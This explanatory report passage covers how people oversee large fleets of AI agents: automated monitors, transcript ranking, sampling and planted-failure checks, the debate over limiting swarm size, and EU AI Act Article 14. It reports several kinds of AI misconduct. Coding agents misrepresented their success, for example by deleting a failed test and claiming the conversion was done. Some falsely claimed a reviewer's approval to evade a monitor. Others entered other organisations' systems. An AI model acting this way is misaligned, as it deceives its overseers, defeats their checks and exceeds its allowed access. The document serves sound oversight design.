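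Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2 percent. In one, an agent was asked to update a set of tests and deleted one that it had failed to convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but reported in its summary that the tests were converted.

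A display that relies on such summaries will mark this job as complete. If 30,000 agents each finished one session and misrepresented success at the same rate, 600 of the jobs marked complete would have seriously misleading reports. This figure is only an illustration, since the rate could be quite different for other agents and tasks. The display should take status from evidence that the agent doesn't write. For example, software could count the tests before and after the job and flag any that have disappeared.

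Zhang also found severe cases of agents evading a monitor in about 2 percent of sessions. Some agents had falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Software that checks agents therefore needs to get approvals directly from the reviewer.

### Letting software choose what people see

Software does nearly all of the checking on Anthropic's own fleet of agents. According to Mint, every action passes through an automatic monitor before the agent can carry it out. In August, the monitor assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks at transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, which sends about 50 of the most urgent cases to people.

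The second system flags one or two of every thousand transcripts, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one to two million.

Fifty cases a week is manageable. At half an hour each, they take 25 hours, which leaves reviewers time to think. Reviewing all 100,000 flagged transcripts at the same pace would take 1,250 people working full time. Reviewing a few cases carefully may also avoid some of the fatigue that comes from approving requests all day.

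But reviewers can't tell from a short list how many serious cases it leaves out. Suppose the flagged transcripts contain 200 serious cases and people read only the top 50 transcripts. Even a perfect ranking would leave 150 serious cases unread. Now suppose there are 40 serious cases and the ranking puts only 10 of them in the top 50. The reviewers would find 10 serious cases and 40 minor ones, and might reasonably conclude that they had seen all the serious cases, because they would have no way of knowing about the other 30.

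One way to check the software is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts it passed over. This works much better for common failures than for rare ones. If reviewers read *n* random transcripts and find no problem, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Reading 300 clean transcripts rules out a rate above about 1 percent at that confidence level, but a rate just under 1 percent would still mean nearly 500,000 problem transcripts among 50 million. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence, people would have to read about 300,000 transcripts and find no problem.

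Planting known failures is a more efficient test. If the company plants 40 and 30 of them reach a person, the ranking catches about 75 percent of failures of that kind. The method is similar to showing test conflicts to a tired supervisor, but it mainly tests the software. It doesn't measure how well the ranking catches kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

Ranking also works less well if the software scores each transcript separately. In the data-import example, each agent's transcript would look harmless, and the problem would appear only when somebody compared the two. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as immediate threats, but gives no figures on how well the monitoring does this.

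### Should anyone run a swarm that nobody can follow?

One answer is to avoid having that many agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026), who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms. He believes a person needs to be able to follow what the agents are doing, and thinks this is possible with "perhaps fewer than ten" of them. With more than that, he thinks not even a team of people could keep track. He also thinks the potential for trouble grows with the number of agents, and cites several cases in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems.

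The main objection to Davenport's limit of ten agents per person is that the number of agents is a poor measure of how hard they are to oversee. One commander directed a swarm of up to 100 robots through rehearsed tactics, whereas three coding agents can write far faster than a person can read. The limit would rule out the swarm but allow the coding agents. Davenport doesn't say how he arrived at ten. The limit would also be expensive, because a fleet of 30,000 agents would need more than 3,000 people on duty at all times.

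Davenport has a good reply to part of this, which is that people can direct a swarm, as the robot commanders did, without knowing what each member is doing. A company also can't assume that a large fleet is just many small, separate jobs. The 1,200 agents that METR studied were meant to be isolated from each other, and a supervisor who relied on that would have had no reason to look for messages between them.

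Others would keep the large fleets and have software watch them, with people reviewing selected cases. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, think AI will be better than people at spotting problems in real time when there are many agents, but they don't claim the tools are ready. Recording everything an agent does is expensive, and the records are often spread among companies that don't share them. Checking a model's output as it is produced can raise the cost of running it by more than 20 percent. People also have to deal with whatever the software flags. In computer security, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, 71 percent of staff report burnout.

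The strongest objection to this approach is that people who see only what the software selects can't discover what it consistently misses. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts with automated tools and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, but an incident from January did not come to light until August. A search that takes months to find an incident can't stop it, though the report doesn't establish that the monitors now checking Anthropic's internal agents would have missed this one.

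Using more agents as monitors doesn't answer this objection, because somebody still has to know whether the monitors work. According to Davenport, a Google DeepMind paper predicts that agents will monitor each other but describes how they will do so as an important unsolved problem. If the monitors are built on the same model as the agents they check, they may also fail in the same situations.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the limit depends on what the agents can do. Because a person can reject a proposed answer, light review may be acceptable for ten thousand agents that can only read documents and propose answers, while ten agents that can delete customers' records may need approval for each deletion. A company could also let a fleet grow only as long as its monitors kept catching a set share of planted failures. This would drop Davenport's requirement that a person follow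 every agent, but still stop a company from adding agents faster than it could check them.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The amount of oversight must match the system's risk, how independently it acts and the setting in which people use it.

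By law, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or ignore that output and stop the system safely. They should stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a computer's advice. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

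Article 14 doesn't limit how many agents one person can oversee or require someone to watch every action. A display that summarises or ranks agents could therefore comply, but only if it lets people notice abnormal behaviour. If they can't notice it, a button that stops the whole fleet would not be enough. Many of the coding agents described here probably fall outside the article, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

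The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.
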